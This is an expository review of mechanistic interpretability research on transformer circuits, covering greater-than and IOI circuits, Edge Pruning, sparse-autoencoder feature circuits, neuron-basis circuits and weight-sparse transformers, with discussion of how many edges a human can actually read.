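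Hanna and colleagues write that they cannot conclusively explain how each neuron gets the right activation for each start year. They found that the information entering the MLP layers arranges the start years in order along a curve, which a comparison could use, but deleting the dimensions that contain the curve hardly changed the model's performance. Removing all the start-year information that a linear method could find in the heads' output lowered the score only from 81.7% to 64.7%. The layers might work as a lookup table, with a memorised list of later years for each start year.

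The greater-than circuit handles the prompt "The price of that watch ranges from $ 1732 to $ 17" well. It also activates for prompts like "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", where the answer should be an earlier year, but the model predicts a later one. For "1732 is smaller than 17", which the circuit could solve, GPT-2 relies on other heads and layers and repeats 32. Someone who knew only what the circuit computes could predict the first result but not the other two. Understanding the circuit includes knowing when the model uses it, which Hanna and colleagues learned by trying more prompts.

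### Counting the bits

Naming the 68 edges of the greater-than circuit takes only about 700 bits, roughly as much information as a line of text, although having so few edges makes the circuit look nearly explained. Picking one edge out of 32,000 takes log₂(32,000), or about 15 bits, so picking 68 takes about 1,020. The order of the list doesn't matter, which saves log₂(68!), or about 320 bits.

One MLP layer in GPT-2 small takes in 768 numbers, passes them to 3,072 neurons, and turns the result back into 768 numbers. This takes 2 × 768 × 3,072, or about 4.7 million, weights, not counting bias terms. The circuit uses four such layers, so its MLP layers alone have almost 19 million weights. The IOI circuit has 26 attention heads, each with four 768-by-64 matrices, or 196,608 weights, for a total of about 5.1 million.

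A person doesn't need to know all the weights to understand one task. For greater-than, it would be enough to know how layer 10 affects each of the 100 possible endings for each of the 97 start years. That is a table of 9,700 numbers, and "raises later years" summarises most of it. The gap between the edge list and an explanation is therefore much smaller than 4.7 million weights. But the table describes what the layer does on one type of prompt and leaves out how. The 700-bit edge list contains none of the table's information, and it could be exactly the same if layer 10 computed something completely different.

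Treating each neuron as a unit would include the calculation in the graph but make the graph much larger. Even the ten neurons that Hanna and colleagues added together only roughly approximate one of the four layers.

### A thousand edges out of four million

*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) replaced ACDC's one-at-a-time tests with a search over all the edges at once. Each edge gets a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of its normal value it carries, with the rest coming from its corrupted value. The method adjusts all these numbers together by gradient descent to match the model's predictions while keeping few edges, then rounds each number to 0 or 1. On a varied set of IOI sentences, it found a circuit as faithful as ACDC's, though ACDC's had 2.65 times as many edges. With 400 examples, Edge Pruning took 49 minutes and ACDC took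 more than eleven hours.

This speed let them study CodeLlama-13B, a model more than 100 times the size of GPT-2 small. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". Of the 3,872,820 edges in the model's graph, Edge Pruning kept 1,041 when the prompt gave an instruction and 1,464 when it gave worked examples. Both circuits came within three percentage points of the full model's accuracy.

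The 1,041 edges are 0.03% of the graph, one-eighth of the greater-than circuit's share, but there are fifteen times as many of them. By coincidence, Conmy and colleagues also count 1,041 edges in the handmade IOI circuit, where they make up about 3% of GPT-2 small. A person reading either circuit would have the same number of connections to go through, though the percentages differ by a factor of more than 100. The percentage measures how much of the model the researchers could discard, and it shrinks as models get larger even if the circuit stays the same size.

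Bhaskar and colleagues write that circuits in large models can have hundreds of edges even at very high sparsity, and that interpreting them fully remains challenging. They examined one small region of the CodeLlama circuit by hand, formed a conjecture about it, and left the rest for later.

But even without naming a single unit, they found evidence that CodeLlama uses much the same mechanism whether the prompt explains the task or shows examples of it. The circuits for the two kinds of prompt share 653 edges, which is 62.7% of the smaller circuit and over 1,700 times the overlap expected by chance. With only those shared edges, the model answers 72.5% of the instruction prompts correctly, compared with 82% for the full model.

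### Explaining what the search has found

The people who build these tools can fairly reply that they never offered a subgraph as the whole explanation. Conmy and colleagues describe a workflow in which researchers work out what each unit does after ACDC has finished, and they name automating that step as a direction for future research. Finding a subgraph also makes the later work much smaller. Hanna and colleagues could concentrate on the 3,072 neurons of one layer, instead of all 36,864 in the model, because they already knew that the layer mattered. The objection is then to treating the edge count as a measure of understanding, a mistake that readers of these papers make more easily than the researchers who wrote them.

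Labelling 26 heads by hand took a research team a whole paper. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can do this work. They built a benchmark of 84 circuits with 163 labelled components, in small transformers that implement known programs for tasks such as counting and sorting. Because the researchers know the program, they know what each component is for. Their agent, HyVE, writes code to inspect one component at a time, proposes a role for it, intervenes on it to test the proposal, and tries again if the test fails.

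| Model running the agent | Role category correct | Quality of role descriptions (0 to 1) | Overall task correct | Code ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

Always choosing the most common of the five role categories would score 44%, because it covers 72 of the 163 components. The description scores are a better guide to whether an agent understands a component, and the best is 0.59. The agents also saw examples of each circuit's inputs and outputs, so they could sometimes describe the overall task correctly without understanding the circuit. The circuits are also very small, averaging fewer than two components.

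The stronger models usually proposed roles that fitted what they had observed. They went wrong later, when their plans for testing a role were incomplete, their code failed, or their tests didn't show whether a proposal was right. Newer models may do better. In a trial on a naturally trained model, Llama-3-8B, the agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained 8 of the 10 components in a circuit for adding three numbers. With GPT-5.4, it got 6 right and 3 partly right.

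Khan, Kohli and colleagues left IOI out of the benchmark because a model might remember the published answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows this happening with GPT-5, which listed the IOI circuit's main classes of head and referred to the roles in published work. GPT-5 credited that work to Anthropic, although the researchers were at Redwood Research and Berkeley. It also described the S-Inhibition heads as lowering the repeated name's score directly, whereas Wang and colleagues found that they steer the Name Movers' attention. An evaluator who only checked the list of roles would mark most of the answer correct.

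The explanations are hard to score even when the model writing them has the circuit data in its prompt. *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations* (Mahale, 2026) used a language model to turn measurements of six IOI heads into sentences, and scored them 99% for quality. Explanations scored higher for mentioning specific heads, percentages and both names, and no human evaluators tested whether the sentences helped. In the same study, ablating the six heads lowered the logit difference by 22%, while ablating six randomly chosen heads lowered it by 28.8%. The difference is weak evidence because the study used only 50 prompts, but a fluent explanation of those six heads could score very well while leaving out most of what produces the answer.

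### Mistakes that the circuits don't make

The reply also assumes that the search has found the parts responsible for the model's behaviour. For IOI, a test based on the model's mistakes now gives some evidence against this. A circuit that always gave the right name would match the model almost perfectly, because the model is nearly always right, but it would match none of the model's errors.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, measured agreement separately on prompts that GPT-2 small gets right and prompts that it gets wrong. They compared the handmade IOI circuit with circuits from ACDC, Edge Pruning and EAP-IG, a faster method that estimates each edge's importance from gradients. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with averages, all four circuits agreed with the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4% to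 41.7% of the prompts it got wrong. On the wrong prompts, the handmade circuit agreed 15.2% of the time, and the EAP-IG circuit, which has 6,498 edges, had the highest agreement.

GPT-2 small makes few errors on this task, so few appear in the search, but that explains at most part of why the circuit reproduces them poorly. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the total weight in ACDC's objective, agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. They also tested a Gemma model on hard science questions, which it got wrong 38.4% of the time during the search. A circuit with 1% of that model's edges still reproduced 80.3% of its correct answers but only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

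They then added heads back to the handmade IOI circuit, choosing those that reproduced the most of the model's errors. They added 63 units, each a head at a particular position in the sentence, which was more than the number of heads in the original circuit. In a test on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong, the additions raised the circuit's agreement with the model from 14.2% to 75.1% on the model's errors and lowered it by 0.41 percentage points on its correct answers. The chosen heads did better than matched random additions. In one example, the restored heads changed where the Name Movers attend, and the circuit then produced the model's mistake, Courtney in place of Sara. The original circuit scored well on faithfulness without these additions.

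Not every small circuit fails this test. On a task about completing Python documentation, one EAP-IG circuit reproduced the model's errors slightly more often than its correct answers, though it was only moderately good at either. A rough check is also possible for CodeLlama, where the circuit for instruction prompts gave the same answer as the model on 90% of prompts and was 2.75 percentage points less accurate. If every answer was True or False, the circuit must have corrected the model on about 3.6% of prompts and introduced errors on another 6.4%. The model was wrong on 18% of prompts, so the circuit would have repeated about four-fifths of its errors.

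### The same MLP layers for every task

A circuit for one task should also differ from the circuit for another. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, checked this on six tasks, including IOI, in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. They found the 10% of units that mattered most on each of 1,000 prompts, and defined a task's circuit as the units in that top 10% for at least half of the prompts.

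When Li and Subramani used attention heads and whole MLP layers as units, the circuits were stable. On a typical prompt, 88.6% of the important units belonged to the task's circuit. But the circuits weren't specific to their tasks. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuit for a different task, or 5.4 points more with another method of ranking the units. When they used single neurons as units, ablating a task's own neurons did far more damage than ablating another task's, but only about 4% of the important neurons on a typical prompt belonged to the task's circuit.

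They didn't test GPT-2 small, and ablating whole MLP layers could damage a model's general abilities as well as its method for a particular task. But the circuits overlap because they consist largely of the same MLP layers. In the two Gemma models, MLP layers made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the units that EAP-IG selected. Listing a late MLP layer as part of the greater-than circuit therefore reveals little about how the model compares years, until someone examines the inside of the layer as Hanna and colleagues did.

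## Subject-verb agreement traced through neurons and through learned features

The greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small treats each MLP layer as one unit, which hides how the model compares the years. Researchers can look inside a layer by using its neurons as units, or by training sparse autoencoders and using the learned features. Two research groups have tested these options on the same task, choosing the verb form that agrees with the subject. After "The athlete that the managers like", the next word should be "does", not "do", although the nearest noun is plural.

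### Building a circuit from SAE features

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, studied Pythia-70M, a language model with only six layers. They trained SAEs on the output of every attention and MLP layer, and on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Each SAE has 64 times as many features as its input has numbers. When the graph includes all the features and error nodes, it computes exactly what the model does.

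Marks and colleagues measure a feature's effect using pairs of inputs, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". The effect is how much log P("are") − log P("is") would change on "The teacher" if that feature had the activation it has on "The teachers". P is the probability the model gives a word.

Attribution patching estimates each feature's effect from gradients, because running the model once for every feature would take too long. A gradient is the slope of the score with respect to an activation, and one backward pass gives all the slopes at once. The estimate is the feature's slope multiplied by the change in its activation.

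Attribution patching is inaccurate when the slope changes between the two activation values. Suppose the score stays flat until a feature's activation passes 0.5, then rises by 1 for each unit of activation. If the feature is at 0 on one sentence and 1 on the other, swapping its value would raise the score by 0.5. But the slope at 0 is zero, so attribution patching estimates no effect. Integrated gradients averages the slope over several points between the two values. At 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, the slope is 1 at five of the ten points, so the average is 0.5 and the estimate is correct.

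Marks and colleagues found that attribution patching estimated the effects of most features accurately but underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, so they used integrated gradients with ten points. They kept the features and error nodes whose estimated effect exceeded a threshold, then did the same for edges. An edge from A to C should reflect only A's direct effect on C, so they subtracted any effect that passes through a unit between them.

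### A circuit with 86 nodes

The faithfulness score is 0 for a model with every unit replaced by its average and 1 for the full model. On average over four types of sentence, circuits of learned features with fewer than 100 nodes scored above 0.5. Circuits of neurons needed about 1,500 nodes to reach 0.5.

They raised the threshold for sentences with a relative clause, like the one about the athlete, so that the circuit would have few enough nodes to label by hand. This left 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21, well below the average for circuits of about that size. Sentences with relative clauses may therefore need more nodes than other sentences.

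The labels describe an algorithm. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and features in later layers promote verb forms that match. Other features detect the start of a relative clause or prepositional phrase. At the end of the clause, attention carries the subject's number to the position where the model chooses the verb. The circuit for prepositional phrases, as in "The secretaries near the cars", shares over 85% of its features with the circuit for relative clauses. Someone who understood one circuit would know most of the other, which suggests that the description is more than a list of labels. However, the description accounts for only about a fifth of the behaviour.

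The error nodes account for some of the rest. The researchers estimate that errors make up 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations. When they removed the error nodes for the residual stream, the model's performance dropped severely, and even large circuits could not recover it. Removing the errors for attention and MLP layers did less damage. Ablating just a few features destroyed the model's ability to do the task, even with every error node left in place. So the labelled features are necessary for the behaviour, but not sufficient without the error nodes.

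Marks and colleagues also automated the search by grouping similar predictions and finding a circuit for each group. In one group, the circuit predicts the word "to" through two separate mechanisms. One responds to words that can come directly before "to", as in "They were excited to", and the other responds to an object between the verb and "to", as in "They asked us to". The connections between features revealed this difference, while the list of predictions had seemed to have a single cause.

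### Ratings on a scale of 0 to 100

People also rated how interpretable the units were. For each one, they saw the words that activated it most, the words whose probability changed most when the researchers ablated it, and examples of it in context. They wrote a description and gave a rating from 0 to 100. The average ratings were:

| Where the units came from | SAE features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
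| Chosen at random | 52.8 | 32.6 |
| Most influential in the relative-clause task | 62.3 | 30.2 |
| Most influential in a classifier of biographies | 81.5 | 36.0 |

The units in the last two rows are the 30 with the largest effects on the task. Features that mattered for a task got higher ratings than random features, which is encouraging because someone reading a circuit has to understand them. Neurons got low ratings, and the influential neurons in the agreement task were rated slightly lower than random ones.

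The raters, whom Marks and colleagues call crowdworkers, were machine learning researchers from the Slack channel of ARENA, a group interested in AI safety, so they may have been better at the task than most people. Even so, they often labelled a feature by topic, such as "text about politics", and overlooked grammar, such as "plural nouns". In a circuit for grammatical agreement, a topic label can sound sensible and still miss what the feature does. The ratings measure how interpretable a unit seems to a person, and Marks and colleagues did not check whether the descriptions correctly predicted when a unit would be active.

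### Removing gender from a classifier

A better test of a label is whether someone can use it to change the model as intended. Marks and colleagues tested this with SHIFT, a method for removing a classifier's reliance on the wrong information. They trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using data in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. Gender alone was enough to separate the two groups, and the classifier mostly relied on it.

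The circuit for this classifier contained 67 features. The researchers read the evidence for each one and judged 55 irrelevant to profession. One of the 55 responded to female-related words in biographies of women and promoted words like "husband" and "née". Among the features they kept was one that responded to words such as "RN" and "nurse". They then set those 55 features to zero and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

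| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing 55 features (SHIFT) | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| After removing 55 neurons, chosen using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

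The predictions of a classifier that ignored gender would match gender about 50% of the time. SHIFT came close to this rate without any labelled examples of male nurses or female professors. The researchers abandoned the same procedure with neurons because they could interpret essentially none of them. Neurons did much worse than features even when the researchers chose the neurons using balanced data.

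This is good evidence that people can interpret SAE features well enough to act on them. The case was easy in one respect, because the researchers had built the bias into the data and knew to look for gender. The experiment also tests only the units, since the researchers judged the features one at a time and the procedure would have worked just as well if the circuit had no edges.

### Five sentences in GPT-2 small

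In a post on the forum LessWrong, David describes trying to use the edges as well. His project rebuilt the circuit-finding method of Marks and colleagues for GPT-2 small and tried to explain individual predictions completely. He reasoned that if a circuit explains a prediction, the last and most influential feature should make sense, and so should the features leading to it.

He tried five prompts. For "Copyright (C", the top feature promoted closing parentheses, and the model gave the closing parenthesis a probability of 82%. For "To be or not to be, that is the", it promoted "question". He judged that the other three top features did not predict the model's next word. One of them, for "The biggest name in basketball is Michael", promoted the surnames of various Michaels, which seems to partly explain why the model answered "Jordan", so his standard may be too strict.

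The features further back are a bigger problem, because he could follow the circuit back only one step before it stopped explaining anything. For each of the two successful cases, he looked at the three features that most influenced the top one. Two had no clear meaning and the third seemed to concern casual exclamations. Two of the three were also the same in both cases, although the model was predicting a punctuation mark in one and a noun in the other.

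The test used only five prompts and one person's judgement. The project also used the simpler gradient estimate, which Marks and colleagues found to be too low in early layers, so it may have picked the wrong upstream features. But the failure is consistent with the SHIFT results, which don't test whether a clearly labelled feature also has inputs that make sense. David blames the SAEs, which approximate each layer separately, and thinks circuits need features that span several layers, as in Anthropic's work with cross-layer transcoders.

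### Neurons before the down-projection

The low ratings for neurons don't show that learned features are the only readable choice, because the neurons in that comparison were of a different kind from those that Hanna and colleagues examined in GPT-2 small. Hanna and colleagues examined the 3,072 numbers that a layer's nonlinear function produces, before a matrix called the down-projection turns them into 768. Marks and colleagues used the numbers that come out of the down-projection, along with those in the attention output and the residual stream.

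Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used the activations from before the down-projection. They had reason to expect these to work better than the layer's outputs, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so it matters which neuron carries a piece of information. Each output number is a weighted sum of all the neurons, and a network could mix information across these numbers without changing what the layer computes.

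Arora and colleagues tested this on the same agreement sentences with Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model than Pythia-70M. With integrated gradients, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs at similar faithfulness. Circuits of SAE features were somewhat smaller still, but changing how they estimated each unit's effect eliminated that difference.

### RelP

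Their estimate, RelP (relevance patching), needs one backward pass, compared with the ten needed for integrated gradients. For any given input, a nonlinear function's output equals that input times some factor. RelP holds this factor fixed during the backward pass, so the slope no longer depends on how the function bends nearby. It also holds the attention weights fixed.

Llama's MLP layers need one more correction because they multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. If these are 2x and 3x, then at x = 1 their product is 6 but its slope is 12. Multiplying the slope by x credits the input with 12, twice the actual output. RelP halves the gradient at each such multiplication so that the credits add up to the output.

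Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, compared estimates from attribution patching and RelP with the effects they measured by swapping activations. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large on the name task, the correlation with the measured effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. Part of the apparent difference between neurons and features may therefore have been noise in the estimates.

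Using RelP, Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons were enough to match the model's agreement behaviour almost perfectly, and that ablating them removed almost all of that behaviour. This circuit was as sparse as the SAE circuits. Results were similar with integrated gradients in two Gemma models, where circuits built from MLP activations were again about 100 times smaller than those built from MLP outputs and close in size to SAE circuits.

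Because the attention weights are fixed, however, the estimate does not account for what makes an attention head attend to one word instead of another. The neuron circuits also contain no attention heads, which keep running while the researchers ablate neurons. In a sentence with a relative clause, attention carries the subject's number to the verb, so a circuit of 200 neurons leaves out a step that the 86-node circuit includes.

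### A hundred thousand edges

The figure of 200 is for neurons, and edges are much less sparse. Arora and colleagues tested edges among the 1,000 most influential neurons, which have up to 500,000 possible connections between them, and needed about 100,000 to get above 80% faithfulness. They describe this as 10% of the candidates, though by their own count it would be at least 20%.

That is an average of 100 edges per neuron, and about 100 times as many edges as in the CodeLlama circuit that Bhaskar and colleagues found hard to interpret fully. These edges might still follow a simple rule, as the clock's 24 edges do, but the researchers do not offer one. A person could check labels for 200 neurons in a few days, but tracing how the neurons affect one another would be much more work.

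### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Arora and colleagues also traced how the chat version of the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. After excluding 12 neurons that were active on almost every task, they found 257 influential ones. They then picked 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Anthropic had earlier found the same kinds of groups in another model, using learned features.

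They tested the groups by steering, which means multiplying the activations of some neurons by a chosen number while the model runs. If the label "Texas" is right, suppressing that group should make the model name the capital of some other state, and it did. Every group except "state" changed the model's top answer in the way its label suggested, which is five of the six. Rescaling just one neuron in the "say a capital" group could make the model name the state instead of its capital on most of the 50 similar questions.

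These tests are much stronger evidence for the labels of the chosen neurons than a reader's impression would be, because someone had to predict what would change. They are weaker evidence about the circuit as a whole, because the 23 neurons are 9% of the 257 and the researchers chose them for being easy to describe. Steering shows that these 23 influence the answer, but a reader still doesn't know what the other 234 do.

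Arora and colleagues list as a limitation that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They want better ways to group neurons and to describe them automatically.

### Which units are easier to read

The case for neurons is that they are already part of the model, so a circuit made of them has no error nodes. Arora and colleagues allowed error nodes into the SAE circuits and counted each as a single unit, which slightly favours the SAE circuits when node counts are compared.

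SAE features have other faults that node counts don't reveal. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary divides one concept among several features. A single feature for plural nouns might become separate ones for plural people and plural animals, which adds units to a circuit without adding any step to its algorithm. In feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate on some of the words it should cover, as when a "begins with e" feature stays off for "elephant", so its label is wrong for those words. Researchers also have to train the SAEs, and may have to do so repeatedly to study how a model changes during its own training.

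But equal sparsity doesn't show that the two kinds of circuit are equally readable. Neither study had people rate Arora and colleagues' neurons on the same scale as SAE features. The scores of around 30 to 36 are for a different kind of neuron, so they don't answer the question. The evidence for features includes SHIFT, in which people used the features' labels to make a change that worked on new data. The steering tests are the nearest equivalent for neurons, but they cover a small selection.

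The neuron labels from the agreement task are also discouraging. Arora and colleagues examined a 500-node circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars". One influential neuron was automatically labeled "presence of the token 'podem'", a Portuguese verb form. When the researchers read its examples themselves, they found that it has negative activations on English plural subjects such as "they". A neuron can have a sensible role that its label misses. It can also have two roles, since positive and negative activations often go with different words, so the researchers give each neuron two descriptions.

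### Sorting neurons into groups

In *ADAG*, the same researchers tried to solve the problem of having too many neurons to interpret. Their program groups neurons that are activated by similar input words and promote similar output words. It sorted the neurons for the whole set of capital questions into 64 groups, which a language model then labelled. The model being studied normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5% on the Dallas question. Ablating the group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Ablating most of the other groups had little effect on the top answers.

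Sixty-four labelled groups are easier to read than hundreds of neurons, but the boundaries between them are not sharp. Their silhouette score, which is near 1 for well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones, was 0.19. The program's language model and an expert both described the groups, and the descriptions were scored by how well another language model could predict a group's behaviour from them. The program's model scored about the same as the expert on what activates a group (0.774 against 0.779) and higher on the group's effect on the output (0.812 against 0.648), but its scores were the best of 20 attempts.

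A second experiment shows that a label can mislead even when the group clearly affects the model's output. The researchers used a prompt that led Llama to give dangerous advice about leftover pills in 28% of its replies. Setting a group labelled "urgent medication reminders" to zero reduced this to 0%. But the researchers concluded that the group seems to handle following instructions in general, so zeroing it could affect more than the medical answers the label suggests.

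## Transformers trained with few nonzero weights

The neuron circuits that Arora and colleagues found in Llama needed about 100,000 edges, partly because each neuron in an ordinary network can read from and write to every channel, or single number, in the residual stream. Researchers at OpenAI tried removing most of these connections during training, so that whatever the network learned would have to use few of them.

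Gao, Rajaram and colleagues released *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* in November 2025 and presented it in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference. Frankle and Bau had already shown that an image classifier can lose five-sixths of its weights without its units becoming easier to label. Gao and colleagues removed up to 99.9% of the weights and made their networks wider to compensate.

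### Keeping one weight in a thousand

The models have roughly the same design as GPT-2 and learned to predict Python code, which OpenAI had generated with two of its own language models. After every training step, the training program keeps the weights with the largest magnitude in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps the same fraction in every matrix, about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again, because it still receives an update at the next step and may then be large enough to displace another. The program keeps all the weights at first and gradually reduces the number, usually over the first half of training.

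Widening a network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights leaves each neuron with fewer connections. If a matrix connecting 1,000 channels to 1,000 neurons has 10,000 nonzero weights, each neuron has ten on average. With 2,000 channels, 2,000 neurons and the same 10,000 nonzero weights, each neuron has five. Gao and colleagues found that wider models with the same number of nonzero weights predicted code better and had smaller circuits. When they removed more weights at a fixed width, circuits shrank but predictions got worse.

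### Twenty tasks and a count of edges

To measure how readable these models are, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one task, it chooses whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. In another, it chooses whether to follow a variable with ".add" or "+=", and the right choice depends on whether an earlier line made the variable a set or a string.

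For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do the task. Their nodes are much smaller than the attention heads and MLP layers that serve as nodes in the GPT-2 circuits. A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or one place where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. An edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel therefore counts as three nodes and two edges.

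The search works much like Edge Pruning, but on nodes instead of edges. Each node has a number between −1 and 1 and stays if that number is above zero. Otherwise the program fixes the node's activation at its average over ordinary code. Gradient descent lowers the sum of the task loss and a small penalty for each node that remains. With a penalty of 0.0001, for example, dropping 100 nodes lowers the sum if the task loss rises by less than 0.01. The keep-or-drop rule has no slope for gradient descent to follow, so the program uses the slope of a smooth curve to adjust the numbers.

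Gao and colleagues usually stopped at a loss of 0.15, the loss of a model that always gives the right answer a probability of about 86%. They let the program rescale the pruned model's final scores to make its probabilities better calibrated, and they say it is unclear whether this is principled.

They had a good reason to use average activations instead of activations from a paired prompt, the method used for many earlier circuits. In the set-or-string task, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so swapping activations between them leaves the name in place, and the search could leave out the nodes that copy it. An average over ordinary code removes the name, which forces the search to keep those nodes.

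Their main measure of interpretability is the geometric mean of the number of edges across the 20 tasks. For two circuits of 10 and 1,000 edges, the geometric mean is 100, while the ordinary mean is 505. Halving either circuit improves the score equally, although halving the larger one would save a reader far more work.

### Sixteen times fewer edges

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicts code equally well. At any given loss on the tasks, the sparse model's circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's. Deleting only a circuit's nodes badly damaged performance, so the model depends on those nodes.

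Some of this difference probably comes from the search, which removes nodes but keeps every nonzero weight between the nodes that survive. Ten channels feeding ten neurons in a dense model make 100 edges, even if most of them hardly matter, whereas the same nodes in a sparse model might share 15. Gao and colleagues say it would be better to prune edges directly. The advantage doesn't depend entirely on counting edges, though. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) counted nodes and mostly found smaller circuits in sparse models too. Drori also found that the pruning method can return circuits that the model doesn't really use.

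Since circuit size is only a proxy for interpretability, Gao and colleagues also tried to read some of the circuits. They chose three tasks because they seemed simple and spent about a researcher-day on each, removing leftover nodes by hand and testing their descriptions of the others by changing activations. No one has reported reading the circuits for the other 17 tasks in the same way.

### Closing a string

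In code such as print("hello"), the model has to end the string with the same kind of quote that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

An attention head does the copying, using three quantities. The last word produces a query, each earlier word produces a key, and the head attends most to the words whose keys best match the query. It then copies those words' values to the last position. The circuit works like this:

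1. The opening quote writes to one residual channel if it is single and to another if it is double.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer combine these channels. One produces a signal that is positive for either kind of quote, and the other produces a signal that is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
3. A head in a later layer uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. Its query is always the same positive number, so it attends to the opening quote and copies the quote's type to the end of the text.
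4. A positive result raises the score of a closing double quote, and a negative one raises the score of a single quote.

Suppose the type signal is +1 for a double quote, −1 for a single quote and 0 for every other word, and the head gives 90% of its attention to the opening quote. The other words contribute nothing, so the result is +0.9 or −0.9, and its sign determines the answer.

This circuit is sparse, and a reader can name its units and state its procedure in one sentence. The names are less reliable outside the task. Gao and colleagues found that some of the nodes have the same meaning on all kinds of code. In one example they picked, a node is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. Other nodes have additional meanings. The query is also only approximately constant. On ordinary code, fixing it at a constant harmed the model's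 predictions about 18% as much as deleting it.

### Counting brackets

The second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. A flat list like `[1, 2` needs `]`, while a nested list like `[[1, 2` needs `]]`. The model computes the nesting depth in a way that a programmer probably wouldn't choose.

Each opening bracket writes to three residual channels, which an attention head in layer 2 reads. This head's query is nearly zero and its keys are constant, so it attends evenly to all the earlier words. Its output is therefore the average number of opening brackets per word, which the circuit uses as its measure of depth. A head in layer 4 then applies a cutoff using an attention sink, a fixed score that draws attention away from the words. The head writes almost nothing when the average is low, because nearly all its attention goes to the sink. When the average is high,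 the attention goes to the words instead, and the head writes a signal that raises the score of "]]".

Averaging can cause errors that a true count of depth would avoid. Suppose the circuit answers "]]" when the average is above 0.07 and "]" when it is below. A flat list with 1 opening bracket in 20 words averages 0.05, and a nested list with 2 in 20 averages 0.10, so the circuit gets both right. If a comment before the flat list contains an unmatched opening bracket, the average becomes 2 in about 24 words, or 0.083, and the circuit should wrongly answer "]]". If the nested list is 40 words long, its average drops to 0.05, and the circuit should wrongly answer "]".

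Gao and colleagues predicted and confirmed that a comment with a stray bracket would make the model treat a flat list as nested, and that long nested lists would make it choose a single bracket. The second failure closely followed the strength of the depth signal. It also occurred in the full model before pruning and in dense models of similar ability.

That is stronger evidence of an understandable algorithm than the name task in GPT-2 provided. Wang and colleagues admitted that someone could have found their difficult sentences without the circuit. Someone might also think of the stray bracket without the circuit, but would have little reason to expect that lengthening a list would change how the model closes it, unless they knew that the model was averaging.

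The description still simplifies what the search returned. Gao and colleagues removed a layer that seemed to repeat the counting step and another that amplified the result, then scaled up two signals to compensate. To check this simplification, they replaced the removed parts' contributions with simple linear functions and ran the model on ordinary code. This did about a fifth as much damage as deleting the contributions. They warn that this kind of rescaling can hide superposition, because it treats several nodes as one.

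### Edges that lead elsewhere

The edge counts above cover only the connections a circuit uses. Gao and colleagues also counted all the edges between a circuit's parts and the rest of the network. They hope people will eventually be able to find circuits by following the weights alone, without first collecting examples of a task. Anyone who tries this will encounter every edge, including those that serve other behaviours.

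| Circuit | Parts in the description | Edges connecting them to the network | Could someone trace it without task examples? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 2 neurons and 2 attention channels | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 | Probably |
| Tracking a variable's type | 7 attention channels | 100 | May be difficult |
| Counting brackets | 6 channels | 283, plus 1,217 for parts that the description omits | Probably difficult |

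The 1,217 extra edges belong to 11 attention channels and 48 neurons. The bracket circuit looks simpler than the string circuit when drawn, with 7 nodes and 4 edges, but its full set of parts has 1,500 connections to the rest of the model. This makes it about 37 times larger than the string circuit by the measure that matters for tracing it.

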